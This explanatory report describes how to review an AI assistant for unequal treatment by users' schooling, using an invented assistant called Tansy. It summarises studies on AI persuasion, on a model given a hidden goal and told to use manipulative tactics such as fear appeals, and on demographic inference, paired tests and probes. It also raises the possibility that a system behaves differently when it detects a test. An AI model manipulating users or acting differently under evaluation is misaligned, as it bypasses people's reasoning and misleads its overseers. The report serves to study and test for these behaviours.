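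*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

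The size of the AI's advantage depended on the choice of people to compare it with:

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Online workers who had done best in a persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

A team that had recruited only ordinary online workers would have reported that AI's advantage was almost twice as large as its advantage over debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, which suggests that AI persuades largely by supplying more information, faster. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

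In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants had volunteered for online studies and were talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion between people who know each other.

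*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from ordinary persuasion on the grounds that manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, while others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, in one version and gave it only the goal in another.

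In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it was not. But the two versions often had similar effects on people, so counting these tactics was a poor guide to the model's influence. Counting Tansy's warnings may likewise be a poor guide to whether its users stay safe. Of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US, 22 showed a significant difference, so a team reviewing a product sold in several countries should test it in more than one.

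The comparison material also matters. Gemini seemed less influential on health than on the other topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the health cards looked like focus group reviews, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' views and search results on the other cards.

Both teams had to protect their participants. An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the persuasion study. All participants gave informed consent, though the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The Google DeepMind study involved more deception, including invented charities and investment funds. An internal committee chaired by independent academics supervised it, and at the end participants watched a video explaining the deception and took a compulsory quiz on it. Akbulut and colleagues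 also ruled out causing real harm, a constraint that limits what any experiment of this kind can prove about serious harm.

To test safely whether a missing warning about mixing bleach and acid matters, Tansy's team shows 300 people one of Tansy's answers, with or without the warning, and asks what they would do next. Everyone receives the correct warning before leaving. The behavioural scientist recruits people with all levels of schooling and asks about their schooling only at the end, because participants who have just said they left school early may feel judged and answer differently. The team has no ethics committee, so it submits the plan to a partner university's committee.

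### The rest of the team

Tansy's review needs skills that a behavioural scientist lacks, such as judging a dose of paracetamol and reading a model's activations. The table lists the skills needed, although one person may have several of them.

| Task | Skill | Likely error if the skill is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Define the trait and choose the cues | Behavioural science | The team measures something else, such as the user's age |
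| Recruit and protect participants | Behavioural science, with experience of ethics review | The sample contains only people who were easy to reach, or someone goes home believing an unsafe answer |
| Judge whether an answer is safe | A toxicologist for cleaning products, a clinician or pharmacist for medicines | A fluent answer with the wrong dose passes |
| Check that questions and answers suit real users | People from the affected group, here those who left school early | The test questions are caricatures, or a warning that seems clear to experts confuses the people it is for |
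| Plan the sample and analyse the results | Statistics | The team reports chance variation as a finding, or misses a real gap |
| Run the tests and keep records | Software engineering | Results from different versions or settings get mixed up |
| Read and change activations | Interpretability research, the study of what networks compute internally | The team mistakes a clue in the wording for the model's belief, or damages the model by steering it too hard and blames the belief |
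| Protect the model and participants' data | Security | Weights or private conversations leak, or the safeguards are so strict that the tests can't run |

People from the affected group should join early. In Wallach and colleagues' example of measuring text that demeans people, members of the groups concerned might point out that a definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". In Tansy's case, a panel of eight people who left school early reads the warnings and writes some of the questions in their own words, which is safer than asking graduates to imitate them. The panel can't speak for everyone with little schooling, but its members may notice a problem the rest of the team has no reason to look for.

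A statistician can keep the review team from overstating the precision of its results. Tansy's team will have 5,000 answers per version, ten to each question, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, the 5,000 answers estimate that version's warning rate about as precisely as 5,000 / (1 + 9ρ) independent answers would. With ρ at 0.5, that is about 909. In that case, an analyst who treats all 5,000 answers as independent will report a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

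### Cost, delay and automated graders

A team like this costs more than two engineers with a list of questions. Participants are often the cheaper part. Contreras, who works independently, paid raters $2.50 a session, or less than $400 in all if each of the 151 raters did one session. Professional expertise costs far more. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, compared with about £12 an hour for the people they were trying to persuade. But a small review may need some experts for only a few days. Tansy's budget, which is invented, covers 63 days of work: 30 for an engineer, 12 for a behavioural scientist, ten for an interpretability researcher, five for a statistician, four shared between a toxicologist and a pharmacist, and two for a security adviser.

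Delay is a more serious objection. Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, much longer than developers usually allow. Tansy's reviewers therefore seek ethics approval before their 30 days begin, and run the paired tests while they recruit participants. If approval comes late, they can still report on the behaviour claim, which they can test without participants.

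There may also be too few behavioural scientists who understand language models. Wallach and colleagues accept that a team can use their method without talking to social scientists, though they advise against this when the stakes are high. They think these conversations help most when a team defines its concept and when it checks the results. A small team could therefore share a behavioural scientist with other reviews, as long as that person joins before anyone writes the test questions.

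Language models can be useful for grading answers when there are 10,000 to read, but their ratings can differ from people's. In Contreras's study, the ratings by people and by a panel of three models had an average correlation of 0.51. The models' ratings of how wordy an answer was followed the word count much more closely than people's ratings did. On one trait, responsiveness, models' self-descriptions matched the automated ratings (0.53) better than the human ones (0.18). That difference is only suggestive because it rests on a single test with no correction for the number of comparisons, but models' self-descriptions and automated ratings may agree with each other while people disagree with both.

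Akbulut and colleagues used an automated grader more cautiously. They checked it against 5,401 human annotations, mostly by online workers, and applied it only to the policy conversations, where they had tested it. They also generated synthetic conversations, but the model used manipulative tactics more often in these than in conversations with real people, so simulated participants can't simply replace real ones either.

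For Tansy, the main danger is a grader that makes more mistakes on one group's answers. Suppose 93 percent of answers in both versions contain a warning, but the grader detects 99 percent of the warnings in formal answers and only 95 percent of those in plain ones, which less educated users receive more often. If every answer to the graduate is formal, every answer to the early leaver is plain, and the grader never marks a warning that isn't there, the measured rates will be 92.1 and 88.4 percent. This false gap of 3.7 points would be enough to trigger the steering tests under the agreement. The toxicologist and the pharmacist therefore grade a random sample from each group without knowing which group each answer came from, and the statistician compares the grader's error rates for the two groups.

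### Pay and other conflicts of interest

Developers often test their own products, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro. The ethics committee's independent chairs were there to protect participants, and ethics approval doesn't make a study's results independent. The researchers consulted outside experts on which tactics to look for, published their methods and reported results unfavorable to the model. These steps make the study more credible, but the company's own staff still decided what to test and how to measure it.

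Public funding removes the commercial motive but not every interest. The UK AI Security Institute paid for the persuasion study and employs several of its authors, who declare no competing interests. The institute does not sell AI models, but because it studies the dangers of AI, it could have an interest in finding them. The institute's policy also prevents the researchers from sharing most of the transcripts, because they often contain personal data and someone could use them to train more persuasive models. Outsiders can repeat the statistical analysis but can read only 24 example conversations.

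Tansy's developer is paying for the review, which gives the reviewers a reason to please it, particularly if they hope for more work. The team therefore agrees on a fixed fee in advance, which an outside party holds and releases when the report is complete, whatever it concludes. The reviewers also agree not to take a job or another contract with the developer for a year.

Past employment is harder to deal with, because a developer's former employees often know best where to look. The team's interpretability researcher left Tansy's developer 14 months ago. Excluding her might leave nobody who can do the job in time, so she stays on the team and declares the connection. She reads and changes activations but does not help grade answers or write the conclusions. If she still held shares in the company, she would have to sell them or leave the team.

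Reviewers can also have an interest in finding problems. The behavioural scientist has argued publicly that chat assistants fail people with little schooling, so it would be awkward for him if the review found no problem. The team will disclose this in the report, and will settle its definition of a warning and its analysis plan before anyone sees an answer from Tansy.

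## What can be tested by querying the system

Tansy's reviewers begin with ordinary queries. They can ask Tansy what it infers about a user, or change one detail about the user and compare the answers. If a system is supposed to predict people's behavior, reviewers can compare its predictions with what people did. They can also check whether its answers about the world are consistent, which helps distinguish gaps in its knowledge of chemistry from unequal treatment of users.

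### Asking the system what it infers

A reviewer can show a system something a person wrote and ask which group the writer belongs to. The answer means little unless the reviewer also knows how often the system guesses when it has no evidence, and how often naming the most common group every time would be correct.

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) made the first comparison. They gave 18 models 212 questions that contain no clue about the person asking, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told the models to infer that person's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. The right response was to abstain, for instance by saying that the trait cannot be determined. A model's response rate for a trait is the share of the 212 questions on which it names a group, so the ideal rate is zero.

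GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed users' traits close to 100 percent of the time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Size did not explain the difference, since some mid-sized models guessed more often than larger ones. The guesses leaned heavily towards users who were male, white, well off, urban and well educated. Caution about one trait did not carry over to others. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but guessed education on more than 95 percent of the questions, so a reviewer who checked only race and gender would have thought it cautious.

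The researchers told these models to guess, and the models may not do so when they simply answer the question. Panda and colleagues examined this for gender by comparing three models' plain answers with their answers for a man and for a woman. The plain answer tended to be slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The effect was moderate at best, and close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had guessed that the user was a man. It also does not prove that the guess influenced the answer, because a question about server maintenance, for example, may lead a model to give a technical answer and, separately, to guess that a man asked it.

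A reviewer needs facts about real people to check whether a system's guesses about them are accurate. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used conversations whose participants had reported their own details. They asked a large model, Kimi K2.6, to choose one option for each trait, which it did for 7,481 conversations. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which is the percentage correct when each user gets one answer per trait.

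| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Naming the most common group every time |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple guess on only two of the seven traits. On education, the trait that matters for Tansy, it did no better than random choice. The test was hard in some ways, because Kimi saw only one conversation per prediction and the researchers had switched off its extended reasoning to save computing costs. But the conversations were real, while some earlier reports of accurate guessing were based on conversations that a language model had written.

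Models can infer traits much more accurately when they have more evidence. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash infer the traits of 891 Australian Facebook users from more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown them. Its inferences were consistently more accurate than guesses based on census figures, including for education and party preference, and at least as accurate as those of human judges. The advertisements were unusually informative because Facebook's system had selected them to suit each user. The study shows what an outsider could learn from the advertisements, but it did not test what Gemini concludes about the people who use it.

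Tansy's team therefore uses direct questions as a rough check of whether Tansy has detected a cue. The team asks about the user's schooling in a separate copy of each conversation, so that the question can't influence the answer under test, and allows "can't tell" as a reply. The team also asks about conversations that contain no cue. If Tansy replies "can't tell" to those but "left school early" when the user mentions having no exams, the cue is at least available to it.

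### Paired tests

Real conversations differ in so many ways that it can be hard to tell why the system's answers differ. Neplenbroek and colleagues added the same questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to thousands of real conversations and compared the advice that three open models gave. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. The recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between two individual conversations.

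The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary suggestions, while those who had discussed looking for a job got lower ones. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower suggestions. A topic can therefore stand in for a group even if the model never infers the user's group. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions, but Panda and colleagues found that an instruction to abstain removed almost all guesses about race and gender. The two studies used different models and instructions, but together they suggest that a developer could stop a system from naming groups while its advice stayed as uneven as before.

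Both versions in a paired test contain the same question, which removes differences of topic but can hide harm that comes from them. Suppose people who left school early ask Tansy more often about unblocking drains, and Tansy's warnings about drain cleaner are poor for everyone. The answers in every pair would match, but those users would still be less safe. The team checks for this by breaking down its results by topic and asking the developer for totals on what people ask.

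The toxicologist and the pharmacist judge that 400 of the team's 500 questions need a safety warning. The team uses the other 100 to check whether Tansy adds unnecessary warnings. Each question has two versions, one with a cue that the user has little schooling and one with a cue that the user has a lot. The team counts the warning as missing from a version if more than half of its ten answers lack it. The results below are invented.

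| | More educated version: warning present | More educated version: warning missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less educated version: warning present** | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| **Less educated version: warning missing** | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| **Total** | 364 | 36 | 400 |

In 336 pairs, either both versions had the warning or both lacked it, and these pairs can't show which version does worse. That leaves 64. If the schooling cue made no difference, they should split roughly evenly, with about 32 each way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the split is from even:

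(44 − 20)² / (44 + 20) = 576 / 64 = 9.0

If the cue had no effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5 percent of tests and reach 9.0 in about 0.3 percent. If the parties have agreed on an error rate of 5 percent, the team can overturn the presumption (Cen and Alur's term) that Tansy treats both users alike.

The statistic does not measure the size of the difference. The warning is missing from 15 percent of the less educated versions and 9 percent of the more educated ones, a difference of 6 percentage points. The standard error, using the same formula as for the developer's test, is √(64 − 24²/400) / 400, or about 2 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.1 to 9.9 points. The developer found a gap of 1 point, but an interval around that result could have reached 4.4 points, so the two tests do not necessarily conflict. The new gap is above the 3-point threshold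 the parties agreed on for allowing steering.

The same figures show how many pairs such a test needs. If *d* is the share of pairs that disagree and *g* is the true gap, the number of pairs that gives an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level is approximately:

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

With *d* at 0.16 and *g* at 0.06, that comes to roughly 346 pairs, so 400 was enough for a gap of this size. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 1,400. With 400 pairs, the team would have detected a 3-point gap only about a third of the time, so finding no significant difference would have been weak evidence that Tansy was fair.

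The team also chose missing warnings as its main measure before it saw any answers. If it had compared 20 features of the answers, such as length and tone, it could have expected one to look significant by chance even if the cue affected none of them.

### Comparing predictions with what people do

Simulators and recommenders need a different test because their developers claim that these systems can predict what people will do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents an ambitious example, Centaur, which models human behaviour in psychology experiments. The researchers made it by further training an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices.

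Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest, so it could not score well by memorising particular people. They scored each model by averaging −log *p* over all choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64 percent), the original Llama 0.58 (about 56 percent), and models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks 0.56 (about 57 percent). Centaur's lead was modest, but it beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

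Predicting the choices of new people in a familiar experiment is a fairly easy test. Binz and colleagues also changed the experiments. Centaur was trained on a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and it still predicted choices well when the same game was about magic carpets. It also handled a gambling task with three options, although none of its training experiments had exactly three.

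Critics of Centaur doubt that its predictions depend much on the task. People's choices tend to follow patterns, such as repeating the last one, and a model can use these patterns without accounting for the person's goal. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage over psychologists' models to such patterns. Centaur beat those models even without a task description, but on other tasks it fell behind them when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices.

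In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) ran a similar check on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four. It beat them on all four when given a false instruction to always answer "J". The second result counts less against Centaur than it seems to, because the record showed that people had not always answered "J", which gave a good predictor reason to ignore the instruction. Centaur did best with the original text, so it made some use of the task description. A reviewer should still try deleting the information that a system supposedly relies on, and be suspicious if its score hardly falls.

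Predicting someone's next choice is also much easier than imitating a person. In one common experiment, option A pays out 80 percent of the time and option B 20 percent, and the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time, because people switch only occasionally. Playing by itself, the same model would stick with A to the end. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play on its own, with each choice based on its own earlier ones. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data for this experiment came from a psychological model, though two other experiments used human data. Centaur made many more errors than people do on a card-sorting test that was new to it.

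The third experiment was the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce this, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task. Binz and colleagues had compared the total reward and a measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues compared the share of best choices round by round. A simulator can match people on one statistic and fail on another, so reviewers should choose the statistics before they see the results, based on what customers will use the simulator for. A firm that uses a model to simulate a thousand customers needs it to behave realistically by itself, which a good record of predicting the next answer doesn't guarantee.

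Other critics object that even perfect prediction would not explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* says nobody had put it through severe tests. This objection matters to a reviewer mainly when a developer claims to have captured how people reason, but a model that ignores basic human limits may also fail where those limits matter. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

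Imperfect simulation can still be useful. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate 25 participants per experiment and argues that theories built on their choices can apply to people. It tested those theories against ten human experiments not used to build them. For a reviewer, this test against human data matters most, however the prediction was produced.

The team can run a small test of this kind on Tansy, although Tansy is not a simulator. The team will have statements from 300 participants about what they would do after reading one of Tansy's answers, and it can ask Tansy to predict those statements. If 240 participants say they would rinse the toilet and wait, predicting that for everyone would be right 80 percent of the time, so Tansy has to be right more often than that. The team will also compare Tansy's accuracy for participants with different levels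 of schooling.

### Testing for one consistent world

In 16 of the 400 pairs, Tansy left the warning out of both answers, so the difference in schooling can't be the reason. Tansy may not have learned that the products are dangerous, or it may produce this fact only when someone asks in a certain way. In another 44 pairs, Tansy left the warning out only for the less educated user. It had the fact available in those pairs, since it warned the more educated user.

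One way to look for such gaps is to ask whether a system's answers could all be true of the same world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, worked this out for worlds with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map, where the state is the current junction and each turn leads to another. They proposed two tests:

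- **Sequence compression:** if two routes end at the same junction, the model should allow the same onward routes from both.
- **Sequence distinction:** if two routes end at different junctions, the model should know which onward routes are possible from one and not the other.

Testers may have to check many steps ahead. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. Almost any column is a legal next move, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. It would seem nearly perfect on a test that checked only the next move.

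The distinction test uses the shortest sequences that are possible from one of two states but not the other. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model separates correctly. Precision is the share of the model's own separating sequences that are correct. The random Connect 4 program has a recall of zero because it treats every position alike.

To test this on a real map, the researchers trained language models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which has 4,580 junctions in their data. The models gave a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time and usually found the shortest route. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers included streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, and the models' performance broke down when the researchers added detours. These were small models trained for one purpose, so the results are limited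 evidence of how well a modern assistant knows a city's layout. But they show that a system can give almost perfect answers to ordinary questions without a coherent picture of the subject.

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) moved from testing a model's outputs on its usual task to testing how it handles a new one. They call their method an "inductive bias probe", though it doesn't read the model's activations. The reviewer gives the model a few examples of a made-up task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, checks how it answers other cases, and repeats this with many such tasks. If the model organises its knowledge around those states, its answers should also depend on them.

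In the simplest version of the test, each state receives a random label, 0 or 1. The score for respecting state is the probability that the model gives the same label to two inputs in the same state. The score for distinguishing state is the probability that it gives different labels to two inputs in different states. A reviewer needs both scores, because a model that labels everything 0 scores 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it. A perfect model would score 1 for respecting state and about 0.5 for distinguishing it, since two random labels agree half the time.

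Vafa and colleagues applied a more general version of this test to a model that predicted the orbits of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's laws, it should have generalized easily from these examples, but its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which data they used. In the board game Othello, models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, rather than by what was on the board.

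Both methods require the reviewer to know the true states, which is feasible for a map or a board game but much harder for people. The 2024 tests also require the system's probabilities for each next word, or many repeated queries to estimate them. The 2025 test usually involves further training on examples, but its definition allows a reviewer to put the examples in the prompt instead, which works with black-box access.

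Tansy's team uses the idea without doing the full calculation. Adding bleach to a toilet that contains limescale remover leaves it in much the same state as adding limescale remover to one that contains bleach, so Tansy should warn in both cases. If the user flushed several times in between, the state is different and the answer may be too. The team also tells Tansy that vinegar belongs on a red shelf and washing soda on a blue one, then asks where lemon juice should go. It repeats this with other products and randomly chosen shelves. If Tansy sorts products by colour or brand when it should sort them by acidity, some of the 16 shared failures may come from its world model.

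### What the answers leave open

The 6-point gap supports the claim that a cue about schooling changes how often Tansy gives a warning, but it doesn't establish that Tansy formed a belief about the user. "I left school without any exams" might lead to shorter, plainer answers that leave out the warning.

More queries can help explain why the warnings disappear. The team sends the same questions with "My neighbour left school without any exams", which uses the same words about someone else. If warnings disappear just as often, the wording is a better explanation than a belief about the user. The team also tests tidy and misspelled versions of the questions with each of two levels of stated schooling. If Tansy drops warnings from replies to misspelled questions even when the writer mentions a dissertation, it is probably reacting to the spelling. These tests can't rule out a belief about the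 user that isn't visible in the outputs, and direct evidence of such a belief requires access to the model's internals.

Tansy may also answer differently when it detects a test, and the real gap could then be larger than 6 points. It may answer everyone more carefully, or a sentence about schooling may signal a test of fairness and lead it to answer the less educated version with special care. The team can compare the gap on its most artificial questions with the gap on those written by the panel of people who left school early. A larger gap on the panel's questions would be a reason to distrust the other results, but similar gaps would not prove that Tansy had treated either set as coming from real users.

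Finally, even a perfect score on 400 questions would not rule out rare failures. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If Tansy had included the warning in its answers to all 400 less educated versions, the rate could still have been 0.75 percent. If such users asked 200,000 questions a month that needed a warning, up to 1,500 answers could lack one. That limit holds only if the test questions are a random sample of what those users ask. It does not cover questions in Polish, photographs of labels, or conversations in which the bleach comes up after half an hour on another subject.

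## What access to the model's internals adds

In the paired test, Tansy's reviewers found a 6-point gap in warnings. Either a belief about the user's schooling or the wording of the cue could explain it. To find out which, the team can now change Tansy's activations as well as read them.

### How a probe works

A probe learns from examples. The researcher collects conversations with users whose trait they already know, runs each one through the model, and saves the activations at one layer and one position in the text, usually the end of a message. Call this list of numbers *h*. For a trait with two values, the probe calculates

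*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w*·*h* is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe separates the two groups as well as it can, but does not change the model. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations not used in training. Most researchers try several layers, because a trait may be easier to read at some layers than at others.

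Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an old open chat model. They had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced a few thousand labelled conversations for each trait. One set of probes read the model's activations after an added prompt about the user and identified the trait correctly 94 to 98 percent of the time. A second set, used for steering, read the activations at the end of the user's message and was slightly less accurate.

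### How much the wording gives away

A language model that plays a college-educated user may well mention lectures and essays, so a program could label many of these conversations by looking for those words. In *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October 2026, the independent researcher Pranjal Garg measured how well this works. Garg trained simple classifiers that used no language model, only counts of words, word pairs and short runs of characters from the same conversations.

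| Trait | Chance | Probes for reading | Probes for steering | Wording alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |

Classifiers that saw only the user's messages did about as well as the reading probes, which all score within the classifiers' interval, and better than every steering probe. The clues about the user are therefore in what the role-played users wrote. Some of these clues come from the model that played the user. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, the scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

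Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish whether the model has a user model. To find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait. Chen and colleagues had taken a step towards this by testing their probes on 19 real users. After six turns, the probes were right 78 percent of the time, and less often for women. This test is fairer because real users don't set out to display their schooling, but it needs its own text baseline to show how much of the 78 percent comes from the model.

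To make probe scores comparable, Garg places each one between two reference points. The floor is the text baseline, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The fraction of the distance that the probe covers is

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Tansy's team asks 1,000 volunteers to send a household question in their own words. Half of them left school by 16 and half have a degree. (These figures are invented, like all of Tansy's.) The team trains a probe on 700 of the messages. On the other 300, the probe identifies the sender's group correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a classifier given only the wording. With a ceiling of 1, *U* is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. The probe's lead is 30 messages, which is unlikely to be chance. McNemar's statistic would be lowest if the two never failed on the same message, and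 even then it would be 30² / 150 = 6, above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84.

The value of 0.33 is approximate. Nobody could tell everyone's schooling from a single question about a drain, so the real ceiling must be below 1. If it were 0.85, *U* would be 0.67. A better text classifier might score 0.76, which would lower *U* to 0.17 if the ceiling were 1. Garg advises researchers to choose the baseline before they look at the probe's score, and to report several baselines, from simple to rich, when no single one is clearly right. *U* becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. With the education floor of 0.97, one more point of accuracy adds about 0.33 to *U*, so Garg relies on the raw scores for that comparison.

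Another large language model would be a demanding baseline, but it may infer schooling from the text just as Tansy does. If Tansy's probe failed to beat it, the team would learn only that Tansy is no better at the inference, not whether Tansy makes it at all.

The formula also works for world models. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Discs in Othello change colour when the opponent traps them, so working out the position from the moves requires tracking the flips. Garg's floor was the accuracy of guessing each square from who had placed the disc there, ignoring flips, which was roughly 80 percent. With squares labelled black, white or empty, a linear probe scored 0.74, below the floor. With squares labelled "mine", "theirs" or empty, relative to the player about to move, it scored 0.99 and covered about 92 percent of the distance from the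 floor to the ceiling. Othello-GPT does track the flips, but it represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

A reviewer who had tested only for black and white could have concluded that the model represented nothing about the board except where discs had been placed. Reviewers could make the same mistake when studying how a model represents people. Tansy might represent something like "needs a simple explanation" without a separate estimate of years at school. A probe for school-leaving age could then do badly even though Tansy represents information about the user.

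Garg's results for another kind of probe, which earlier researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones, suggest how to build a stricter test. When the training statements compared the sizes of numbers and the test statements were translations from Spanish, the published probes scored 0.97. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49, no better than chance, because the wording clues it learned from one subject didn't help with the other. Tansy's team copies this design by training its probe on the messages about cleaning and testing it on those about medicines.

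A high *U* still doesn't establish that the model uses the information, as Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello suggest.

### Finding what the model believes

The volunteers' real schooling is the right label for testing the accuracy claim, but it doesn't work for the belief claim. If Tansy mistakes a professor who types carelessly for someone who left school at 15, a probe trained on real schooling will learn to correct the mistake. Reviewers need to detect the mistaken belief, because it could keep the professor from getting a warning.

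Holmov and colleagues get around this by using the model's own answers as labels. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, has four steps:

1. After each conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, with the options in different orders, and average the probabilities it gives to each option.
2. One copy of the model reads the conversation alone. A matrix *A* compresses its 4,096 activations at one layer, *h*₁, into 128 numbers: *v* = *Ah*₁.
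3. A second copy sees the question about the user but never the conversation. A matrix *B* expands the 128 numbers and adds them to its activations: *h*₂ + *Bv*.
4. Training adjusts *A* and *B*, and nothing else, until the second copy's answers match the probabilities from the first step.

All of the second copy's information about this particular user must come through the 128 numbers, so the researchers can read the belief there. They can also change the numbers and put them back.

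Holmov and colleagues tested three open models on 13 traits, including education, income and the user's intentions. Probes on the 128 numbers recovered the model's preferred answer almost as well as probes on all 4,096 activations, with macro-F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.68 against 0.70 to 0.72. Probes on random numbers scored 0.32. Macro-F1 counts rare groups as heavily as common ones, which matters here because Llama-3.1-8B classified about 94 percent of users as university-educated, so a probe could match it that often by always answering "university". The researchers do not give a text baseline, so some of the probes' success may again come from the wording.

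The researchers' comparison with stated cues matters more to Tansy's reviewers, whose paired test relies on sentences such as "I left school without any exams". The researchers put similar statements before short tasks, such as "I don't have much money" before a question about tax returns, and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at recovering the model's own guesses in natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34.

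Part of that fall may have other causes. The natural conversations differ from the short tasks in subject and length, and they are labeled with the model's guesses rather than declared traits. The stated-cue probes also did somewhat better by AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks users. They scored about 0.66 on natural conversations, where 0.5 is chance, so some of their predictive ability carried over. Even so, a probe that works perfectly on declared traits may reveal little about what a model infers when users declare nothing. Tansy's team therefore trains a second probe on the volunteers' messages, using Tansy's own guesses about schooling as labels and leaving out the cue sentences.

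A model may act on a different belief from the one it states when asked. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) look at behaviour instead. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as someone in Japan, even if it would say that it doesn't know where they live. Choi and colleagues call this a revealed belief.

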